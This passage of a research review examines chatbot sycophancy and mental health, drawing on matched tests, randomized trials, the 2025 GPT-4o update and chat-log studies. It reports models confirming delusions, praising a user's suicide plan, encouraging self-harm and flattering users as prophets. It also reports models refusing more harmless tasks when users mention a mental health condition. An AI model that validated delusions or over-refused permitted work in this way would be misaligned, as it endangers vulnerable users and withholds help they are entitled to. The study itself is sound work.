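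In the delusional conversations, fewer than 5 percent of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored above zero for confirming the delusion. The figure was 41 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53 and 61 percent for three smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B. A score above zero doesn't always mean that the chatbot agreed, because the judge also gave such scores to replies that carried on without addressing the delusion. Rates in the control conversations were all below 6 percent, but they were bound to be low because those conversations contained hardly any delusions to confirm.

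A fairer comparison is how often the chatbots suggested professional or other outside help, because both users needed it. These are the percentages of replies in the last four turns that did so:

| Chatbot | Distress only | Distress with delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97 | 98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 49 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42 | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29 | 6 |

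These figures average over three schedules, in which distress built up at different speeds. In the schedule with four turns per stage, OLMo-3-7B's rate fell from 37.2 to 8.3 percent. The effect varied by model, and Llama-3.3-70B suggested help slightly more often when the user was delusional.

In one pair of conversations, a school principal hints that the world might be better off without them, and OLMo-3-7B recommends talking to a counselor or someone they trust. In the delusional version, the principal announces a specific plan to die and calls it obedience to God. OLMo-3-7B praises the principal's faith and doesn't mention help, even though the danger is much more obvious.

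As this pair shows, the two users don't send identical messages. The delusional users wrote about 7 to 10 more words per message, and the researchers had instructed them to react to validation with excitement and never to correct what the chatbot said about itself. A chatbot that agreed early on therefore faced a more eager user. Some of the difference in replies may come from this eagerness rather than the delusion. The difference probably doesn't come from weaker warning signs, because words related to suicide were slightly more common in the last stage of the delusional conversations. It also remained when Aquilina and colleagues adjusted for message length and vocabulary.

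A language model scored the replies, but its safety ratings agreed well with those of five human annotators, and the main results held up with a different model as judge. Clinicians rated the replies in Shen, Hamati and colleagues' *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026). The researchers paired 79 messages containing signs of psychosis with 79 controls of similar length, structure and content, and sent them to three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025. JAMA Network reports that all three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic messages. GPT-5 did better than the free version, which most people use.

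The good results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may not extend to other commercial chatbots or to much longer conversations. 404 Media describes a separate test that used 116-turn conversations about living in a computer simulation. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini did worst in that test. Aquilina and colleagues also left out persecutory delusions, such as the belief that neighbors are plotting against you.

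Claude Haiku 4.5's safety may have come with a greater tendency to dismiss users' emotions. It scored 0.71 for this on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5. The human annotators agreed poorly about what counts as dismissive, so this difference is uncertain. If it's real, some users might leave for a chatbot that agrees with them.

### Accepting the premise

The chatbots that failed had usually detected the user's distress. When asked to rate it before replying, the models rated it as moderate, the highest level available, in at least 88 percent of the last four turns, whether or not the user had a delusion. OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B still rarely suggested help to delusional users.

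To find out why, Aquilina and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 1,200 replies from 50 matched pairs of conversations. They counted how many replies in a row accepted the user's premises without challenge, and how many in a row offered emotional validation. Then they checked whether the chatbot suggested help in the last stage.

After accepting a user's premises many times in a row, chatbots were slightly more likely to suggest help to users who were only distressed (r = 0.26) but much less likely to suggest it to delusional users (r = −0.44). After a long run of emotional validation, they were less likely to suggest help to either group (r ≈ −0.33 for both). Emotional validation therefore doesn't explain why chatbots did worse with delusional users, but that doesn't mean it is harmless.

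Clinicians would expect this difference. If a user says a breakup has left them unable to sleep, the premise is true, and accepting it leads to advice about getting help. If a user believes God wants them to stop eating, accepting the premise makes a doctor seem unnecessary. Aquilina and colleagues propose that each premise the chatbot leaves unchallenged makes it harder to change course later, and they call this buildup "narrative debt".

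The outcome here is the chatbot's own later reply, not what happens to the user, so the results don't show that the same behavior helps one user and harms another. They show only that it goes with more suggestions of help for one user and fewer for another. The correlations also pool six very different models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely accept delusional premises and nearly always suggest help, while OLMo-3-7B does the opposite. Such differences could produce the negative correlation even if nothing built up within a conversation. To test for narrative debt, researchers could challenge the premise in one early reply and see whether the same model then suggests help more often at the end.

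### Telling the chatbot what to look for

If a chatbot can recognize distress but doesn't act on it, one might try reminding it. Aquilina and colleagues tested several prompts on the four models that had done badly. One prompt had the model assess the user's distress before replying. Another had it assess whether the user was delusional and then write a recommendation for how to respond. The percentages of replies in the last stage that suggested help were:

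| Prompt | Distress only | Distress with delusion |
|---|---|---|
| No added step | 47 | 36 |
| Assess distress | 58 | 38 |
| Assess delusion and recommend a response | 58 | 45 |

Assessing distress helped users who were only distressed but made almost no difference to delusional ones. It also made the models less likely to go along with something harmful, but not when the user was delusional. Even for users who were only distressed, recognizing the danger didn't guarantee a safe reply. In one conversation without a delusion, the model correctly noted that a widow had stopped taking medication with the intention of dying, and then praised her courage anyway.

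A prompt to look for delusions worked better. With a recommended response added, it lowered the average score for confirming delusions from 0.88 to 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 2. The two commercial models averaged 0.03 without any such prompt. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with simulated users, whose delusional language grew much less over a conversation when the chatbot's replies took into account a running score of how delusional the user sounded.

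The prompt can only help if the model is right about who is delusional. OLMo-3-7B missed 80 percent of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 percent of the messages from users who were only distressed. One of these users wanted to try sage and lavender oil on a sick mother instead of hospital medicine. Llama-3.1-8B classified this as a delusion about a divine mission and began questioning the user's beliefs. Some of its questions were reasonable, since giving up the medicine could be dangerous, but many people who believe in herbal remedies aren't delusional.

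A chatbot can also overreact to correct information. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) gave chatbots harmless tasks to complete with software tools. Some versions of the tasks began with a short description of the user's job and hobbies, and others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that description. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 59.5 percent on the tasks with no description, 50.7 percent with the job and hobbies, and 44.6 percent with the extra sentence. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 62.3, 55.7 and 51.9 percent.

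Refusals of harmless tasks also became more common. The effects of the extra sentence were modest, and some could be due to chance because Yildirim made many comparisons. More than half of each drop came from the description of an ordinary job and hobbies, so stigma about mental illness can't fully explain the drops. But the extra sentence gives a chatbot no reason to do worse at a harmless task.

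## Randomized trials of warm and agreeable chatbots

Audits and matched tests examine what chatbots write, so researchers use randomized trials to measure how that writing affects people. Several trials have randomly assigned participants to chatbots that differed in warmth, agreement or emotional engagement. On average, these behaviors had little or no effect on wellbeing over a few weeks, but they changed people's judgments and how attached they became to the chatbot. Few trials checked whether the effects depended on how participants were doing at the start.

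### Voice and topic over four weeks

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice with more expressive intonation and wording. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics, or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

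After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people assigned to the engaging voice ended 0.03 points less lonely than people assigned to text, on a scale from 1 to 4 (P = 0.02). On a five-point scale of dependence, they scored 0.11 points lower (P < 0.001). The neutral voice had similar advantages over text. People assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own, but 0.06 points less dependent. All of these differences are very small.

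Text replies validated users' feelings more often than replies in either the engaging or the neutral voice. An automated classifier also found empathy in 47 percent of text replies, compared with 43 percent of replies in the engaging voice and 29 percent in the neutral voice. The extra validation might explain why text users became more dependent, but text and voice differ in other ways too. For example, people can type about a private worry on a bus without being overheard.

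Participants who chose to talk for longer than five minutes ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. Because participants chose how long to talk, this correlation doesn't show that the extra time caused these outcomes. Longer conversations might make people lonelier, or lonely people might have more free time to talk.

The adjustment for time also makes the comparison between voice and text hard to interpret. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for text, so the voice probably led them to talk longer. Fang and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.10 for daily use and dependence. If each extra minute caused a 0.10-point increase in dependence, the 1.81-minute difference would add 0.18 points, more than canceling the voice's 0.11-point advantage. If the extra time was harmless, the advantage could be real.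 Comparing the groups without the adjustment would give the voice's total effect.

Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks across conditions. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the drop could be due to the season or something else unrelated to ChatGPT.

### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, describes three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, for example in a family dispute. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable"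 or as the opposite.

After discussing their own conflict, people who used the agreeable model rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other participants did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50 percent of those whose model had agreed with them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

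One experiment varied tone separately from agreement by giving the same verdict in either a warm, casual style or a machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to make amends. Agreement did change their judgments, so the results support the distinction between emotional validation and belief validation.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from disapproval rather than agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the agreeable chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.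 Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these results suggest that agreement may have less effect when compared with neutral replies instead of disapproval.

Whether feeling more in the right is harmful also depends on the person. Many Reddit users had at least agreed on who was wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody established who was wrong in the real ones. Some people, including many with depression, blame themselves for things that aren't their fault, and they might be better off apologizing less. The same one-point shift could therefore help one person and harm another, and the trial didn't measure which it did for each participant.

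### Weeks of warmth or agreement

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations, to make it more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses simulated emotion, claims to have had experiences and shows interest in the user. The researchers assigned about 400 people to each of five steering strengths, and also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy.

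People who used the relationship-seeking versions felt 10.3 points more understood, on a 100-point scale, than people who used the relationship-avoiding ones. They were also 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their mood was slightly better right after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

Emotional health, a score combining depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, didn't differ (0.00 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The estimate for social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 and also not statistically distinguishable from zero. Conversations about emotional topics left people with slightly worse emotional health than conversations about policy did (−0.06 standard deviations, P = 0.033). Kirk and colleagues suggest that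 the emotional conversations took the place of something more beneficial rather than doing direct harm. They base this on a comparison with 1,506 people in another study who talked to the model only once, but they did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

Over the month, 23 percent of participants became sadder at parting while enjoying the conversations less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern. The pattern describes questionnaire answers, not a disorder, and emotional health hadn't suffered on average.

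The steering also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement. On separate tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37 percent at the most relationship-avoiding setting to 89 percent at the most relationship-seeking one, although these settings went beyond those used in the trial.

In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues did more to separate warmth from agreeableness by giving all their chatbots the same instructions about tone. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics involving questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because uncritical agreement could do more harm there.

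At the end, people with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, P = 0.022 after correction). They spent no less time with others. They may have been less satisfied because other people seemed less understanding than the chatbot by comparison. The neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. The sycophantic group's emotional wellbeing didn't differ from that of the neutral or challenging groups. Social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, so the result needs repeating.

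### Trials that found benefits

The clearest benefits come from chatbots built for therapy. In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more in the chatbot group. Therabot was supportive but also used standard therapy techniques, and the waiting-list group got neither, so the trial shows that a chatbot can help people who are unwell, but not whether its warmth contributed.

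*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports lasting relief after one session with a chatbot that helped people reconsider their beliefs about a breakup. Participants rated the chatbot 6.26 for empathy and support, and the control system 4.78. A chatbot can apparently question someone's interpretation of events and still seem kind.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness or to relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

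Even a somewhat sycophantic chatbot can improve decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people choices such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

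The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leanings, shrinking the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. It also improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. A more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker benefit, but it didn't significantly widen the gap compared with no chat.

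This result is encouraging for ordinary advice, where a chatbot can supply facts that a person has overlooked. It may not apply to someone with OCD who asks for the tenth time whether the stove is off, because that person usually isn't missing a fact.

### Whether the starting state changed the effect

Most of these trials measured something about participants at the start. They used it in different ways:

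| Trial | Characteristics tested | Did the effect change sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Social contact; dependence and problematic use after one week | Probably not for the engaging voice |
| Cheng and colleagues | Demographics, personality, attitudes to AI | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Starting health only as a statistical control | Not tested in the main results |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Social ties, agreeableness, trust in AI advice | No significant differences in the main outcomes |
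| Conlon and Schwardmann | How often people used AI | No, but frequent users benefited more |
| *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* | Attachment, severity of distress, circumstances of the breakup | No significant differences |

Fang and colleagues come closest to testing vulnerability to the chatbot itself. Compared with text, the engaging voice reduced dependence by an additional 0.13 points for each point of initial dependence. The average reduction was 0.11 points, and the average initial score was 1.45. If the relationship is a straight line, the voice would have helped even someone with the lowest possible score of 1, reducing their dependence by about 0.05 points, compared with about 0.31 for someone with a score of 3.

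However, the "initial" scores for dependence and problematic use came after a week with the assigned chatbot, so they may partly reflect its effects.

The trial's result about social contact is also unclear. Fang and colleagues write that personal conversations reduced contact with others among people who already had little. But their coefficient is −0.04, which would normally mean the loss was greater among people who started with *more* contact. Either way, the effect is small and one of many they tested.

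They also found that people with a stronger tendency toward attachment ended up lonelier. This doesn't show that warmth affects such people differently, because they may have become lonelier whichever chatbot they used.

In the breakup trial, the benefit did not vary significantly with anxious attachment (P = 0.165), avoidant attachment (P = 0.664) or severity of distress (coefficient −0.17, standard error 0.10, P = 0.101). If the sign of the distress coefficient has the same meaning as in the trial's result for age, the most distressed people gained somewhat less. The 95 percent interval for that coefficient runs from about −0.37 to 0.03, so the trial doesn't rule out a meaningful difference.

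The tests by Ibrahim and colleagues covered their four main outcomes, such as feeling understood by other people, but not satisfaction with social life, where they found harm. People with few friends could have become much less satisfied without those tests detecting it.

Cheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence against one kind of reversal. On average, agreement made people feel about one point more in the right. If it had the opposite effect on half of them, the effects in the two halves would have to differ by more than two points, which an experiment with 800 people should easily detect. The researchers conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. But they tested lasting traits and attitudes, and a trait such as proneness to worry only roughly indicates whether someone is depressed or manic this week.

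### How many people a trial needs

Even a trial that tests the right states may be too small. Suppose *N* people take part, half with each chatbot, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ. The average effect is a difference between two means, each from *N*/2 people, so its variance is

2σ²/*N* + 2σ²/*N* = 4σ²/*N*.

Now divide the participants into two equal groups, such as more and less lonely. Each group has only half as many people, so the variance of the effect within it is 8σ²/*N*. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, and its variance is

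8σ²/*N* + 8σ²/*N* = 16σ²/*N*.

A trial needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size, because the variance of the interaction estimate is four times as large. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 percent level, a trial needs about 785 people if the average effect is 0.20 standard deviations, as in the result on social satisfaction. It needs about 3,140 people for an interaction of 0.20 and about 12,500 for one of 0.10.

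Unequal groups make this harder. If a share *s* of participants is in the relevant state, the variance of the interaction is

4σ²/[*N* *s*(1 − *s*)].

When a subgroup makes up 5 percent of participants, the trial needs about 16,500 people to detect an interaction of 0.20, which is 21 times as many as it would need to detect an average effect of the same size.

The interaction is larger when the effect reverses between groups. If a behavior improves an outcome by 0.20 in half of the participants and worsens it by 0.20 in the other half, the effects differ by 0.40, and about 785 people are again enough to detect the difference. But to show that the behavior helps one group and harms the other, a trial needs about 785 people in each group. The total is about 1,570 if researchers recruit equal numbers from each group, but 15,700 if they sample at random and only 5 percent of people are in the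 rarer group. Even then, each result has an 80 percent chance of being significant, so the chance that both are significant is only 64 percent.

By this standard, Kirk and colleagues had enough people to look for a moderate reversal between large groups. Their interval for emotional health was ±0.05 standard deviations. The interval would be about ±0.10 for the difference in effect between the more and less distressed halves of the sample, and about ±0.22 for the effect within a group making up 5 percent of the sample.

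The average effect could therefore be zero even if such a group were seriously harmed. For example, a loss of half a standard deviation in that group would be offset by a gain of 0.026 standard deviations in everyone else.

Larger samples won't help if the people most likely to be harmed aren't in them. Researchers usually exclude people who are psychotic, manic or suicidal, for good ethical reasons. Someone who is manic is also unlikely to complete surveys every weekday for a month. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing participants. None of these trials specifically recruited people with OCD, and none measured how soon participants asked for reassurance again.

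Researchers could study reassurance more safely by reducing it. They could recruit people who already ask chatbots for reassurance many times a day and randomly assign some of them to a version that offers support without answering the question they compulsively ask. Lebowitz's trial of SPACE took a similar approach, with parents in place of the chatbot. Researchers could also include people who ask for reassurance only occasionally, to see whether the change makes the chatbot worse for them.

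### What people prefer

People often rate agreement highly even when it seems to do them no good. In three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreeable replies made participants less willing to repair a conflict, but participants rated those replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In two of the experiments, they were also 13 percent more likely to say they would return to the chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 other people briefly try all three versions of their chatbot without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say it gave the most useful advice.

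First impressions may exaggerate this preference. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging after the first conversation but only 4 points more after the twentieth, and never rated them significantly more helpful. A developer who collects ratings only from single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like such a model a month later.

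People don't always prefer more agreement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's trial, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports average trust of 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. Moderately relationship-seeking models were also more popular than extremely relationship-seeking ones.

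The kind of sycophancy may matter as well as the amount. When Rehani and colleagues had people rate other users' conversations, the raters associated enthusiasm with good qualities in a chatbot and excessive eagerness to please with bad ones. Their views of uncritical agreement were mixed. Users may therefore be more likely to leave a chatbot that is too eager to please than one that cheerfully agrees with them.

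## Chat logs, health records, surveys and case reports

Chatbot trials mostly exclude people who are psychotic, manic or suicidal, but these people do use chatbots, and they appear in chat logs, clinical notes and first-person accounts. These sources show what happens outside a trial, but rarely how the same person would have fared with a different chatbot. The closest they come to such a comparison is over a long weekend in April 2025, when OpenAI made ChatGPT more agreeable for everyone at once.

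### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model's behavior was wrong. That night they changed its system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that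 it does so generally.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but hadn't yet made that work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

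In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback. It also said that no single default could suit the preferences of 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of personalities. That choice would help people whose tastes differ, but it might not help someone in a manic state, who could well choose the most enthusiastic personality.

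The episode could have been a good test for a reversal, because users didn't choose the new behavior and it reached people in every state within two days. Six months later, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the share was the same during the update, that would be about 350,000 people. OpenAI could have used its logs to find users who seemed manic before April 24, then checked whether their messages at night increased during the update and fell afterward more than other users' did. It could also have checked whether people who kept asking the same question asked it more often during the update.

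Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes such an analysis. Even if one did, it would test all the changes together, not agreeableness alone, and a few days may be too short to detect harm that builds up through repetition.

### Counting users in crisis

OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that the same percentage show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, although the groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people.

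The estimates depend on software that looks for rare signs in a huge number of messages, so even a small rate of false alarms matters. Suppose 0.05 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the software catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.03 percent of everyone else, it will flag 0.07 percent of users in total, which matches OpenAI's figure. About 43 percent of those flagged would be flagged wrongly, and the software would miss a fifth of the real cases. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and warns that its estimates may change materially.

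A better count still wouldn't show whether chatbots make people ill. In any group of 800 million people, some will be psychotic or manic whether or not they use a chatbot. A higher rate among ChatGPT users than among similar non-users could mean that chatbots make people ill, or that people who are ill are more likely to seek out a chatbot.

OpenAI published the estimates along with an update to GPT-5 meant to handle these conversations better. It estimated that the new version gave 65 percent fewer undesirable replies in difficult mental-health conversations and about 80 percent fewer in conversations showing emotional reliance. This was another change that reached a very large number of users at once, this time toward caution. OpenAI again reported how the replies changed but not how users fared. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another in 71 to 77 percent of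 cases, so it is somewhat uncertain which replies count as undesirable.

### Emotional conversations with Claude

Most emotional use of chatbots is much less dramatic. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used software to sort about 4.5 million conversations without anyone reading them individually. It classified 2.9 percent as affective, meaning the user came for things like relationship advice, coaching, counseling or companionship. Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10 percent of the supportive conversations.

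The researchers also compared the tone of each user's first three messages with that of the last three. The last three were typically slightly more positive. Anthropic finds this reassuring because it suggests that Claude doesn't usually make people increasingly negative as they talk, but it cautions that the change may not last. The shift in tone may not even reflect a change in mood, because people tend to describe a problem first and then discuss it in more neutral language.

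This measure could be misleading for someone with OCD. A person who asks in a panic whether the stove is off, and gets a firm answer, should sound calmer by the end of the conversation. On the clinical account, that relief strengthens the habit of asking. The researchers didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so they couldn't have seen the doubt return an hour later. They also left out the reinforcement of delusions, which they considered a subject for separate study.

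Claude's behavior also varies with the user and the topic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated judge found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back against Claude and 9 percent when they didn't.

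In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after the user objected. When the researchers gave the newer Claude Opus 4.7 the earlier part of the conversation, it replied that the texts themselves weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout. This reply answers the question honestly and points out the anxiety behind it.

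Assistants tend to agree more when users push back, which makes it hard to learn about harm from logs. If people who can't accept an answer push back more, they will also receive more agreement. If they later turn out to be worse off than other users, a researcher couldn't easily tell whether the agreement harmed them or they were already struggling when they pushed for it.

### Vulnerable users and distorted beliefs

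In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they rated the potential for distorting reality as severe if Claude confirmed a user's delusion.

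Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. In these, Claude sometimes told users that they were under surveillance or that they were prophets, using words such as "CONFIRMED." Usually the user proposed the belief, Claude endorsed it, and the user built on the endorsement. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and immediately regretted it.

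About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had the potential to disempower them, and the more often it seemed to have done so.

This fits the idea that the same behavior is riskier for some users, but there are two other explanations. First, vulnerable users may bring different problems, such as persecutory beliefs, which a chatbot can endorse only if someone mentions them. Second, the same language model rated both the user's vulnerability and the risk from the same transcript, so a message about being followed by the police could raise both scores even if the conversation did the user no harm.

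Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential more often than to the average conversation. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a distorted belief, but well below average when they had apparently acted against their values. Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They treated thanking Claude for opening one's eyes as a sign of an adopted belief and regret as a sign of having acted against one's values, and grateful people give better ratings than regretful ones. Even so, a company that trains on such ratings may reward its model for confirming false beliefs.

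The researchers also studied more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the increase was gradual, unlike the sudden change in GPT-4o. The mix of people leaving ratings may have changed too, and users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude.

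Sharma and colleagues generally want an assistant to help users work out their own values instead of telling them what to do. They write, however, that this approach could harm a user in acute crisis if it delays an urgent safety measure. That is sensible, but they didn't test it.

### Nineteen delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of severe cases. The researchers collected the logs of 19 people who had been harmed, by their own or their families' accounts. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. The researchers had a language model label each message, then checked a sample themselves and found moderate agreement with its labels.

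About half of the participants developed grand scientific theories, such as how to travel faster than light, and about half discussed whether the chatbot was conscious. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another pasted a ritual message into new conversations to bring back the same personality. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

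The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages. Their broad definition includes summarizing what the user just said, which any good listener does. More worryingly, 37.5 percent of the messages credited the user or the user's ideas with grand importance.

In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2 percent of these cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 percent. In 9.9 percent, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Acknowledging the feelings is good practice, so the failure was usually that the chatbot did nothing more.

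In Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'*, Moore argues that a chatbot's enthusiasm and warmth can destabilize someone who is "primed for delusion." If so, the harm would depend on the user, but the study can't establish this because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Other people may have received just as much flattery from GPT-4o and enjoyed it or ignored it. The logs show in detail how a spiral can unfold, but to find out who is susceptible, researchers would need logs from similar people who used the same model and stayed well.

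They would need such a comparison for long conversations too. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romantic talk might keep people chatting, or people who already want to chat for hours might be more likely to become romantic. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

### Does the chatbot influence the user?

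The delusions in these logs might have developed in the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this with messages from the same 19 people. Their statistical model predicts whether the user's next message will endorse a delusion:

log-odds = α + β₁ × (influence of the user's earlier messages) + β₂ × (influence of the chatbot's earlier messages)

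Here α is the person's baseline. Each delusional message adds to the influence, which then decays from turn to turn, and β₁ and β₂ weight this influence. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's next message. Removing the chatbot's messages made predictions of what the user writes next much worse (P < 0.001), which shouldn't happen if the chatbot merely echoed the user.

The model distinguishes four paths of influence:

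| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next message, but this effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker and lasted somewhat longer. The chatbot's accumulated influence on itself was the largest, averaging 1.09, which corresponds to about three times the baseline odds of another delusional message. This is partly because the chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages as the users did.

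This last result agrees with the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, in which a single safer reply made a chatbot's next five replies less concerning. A chatbot that has called someone a prophet tends to keep giving similar replies. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether chatbots can recover from a bad reply, as well as whether they avoid giving one.

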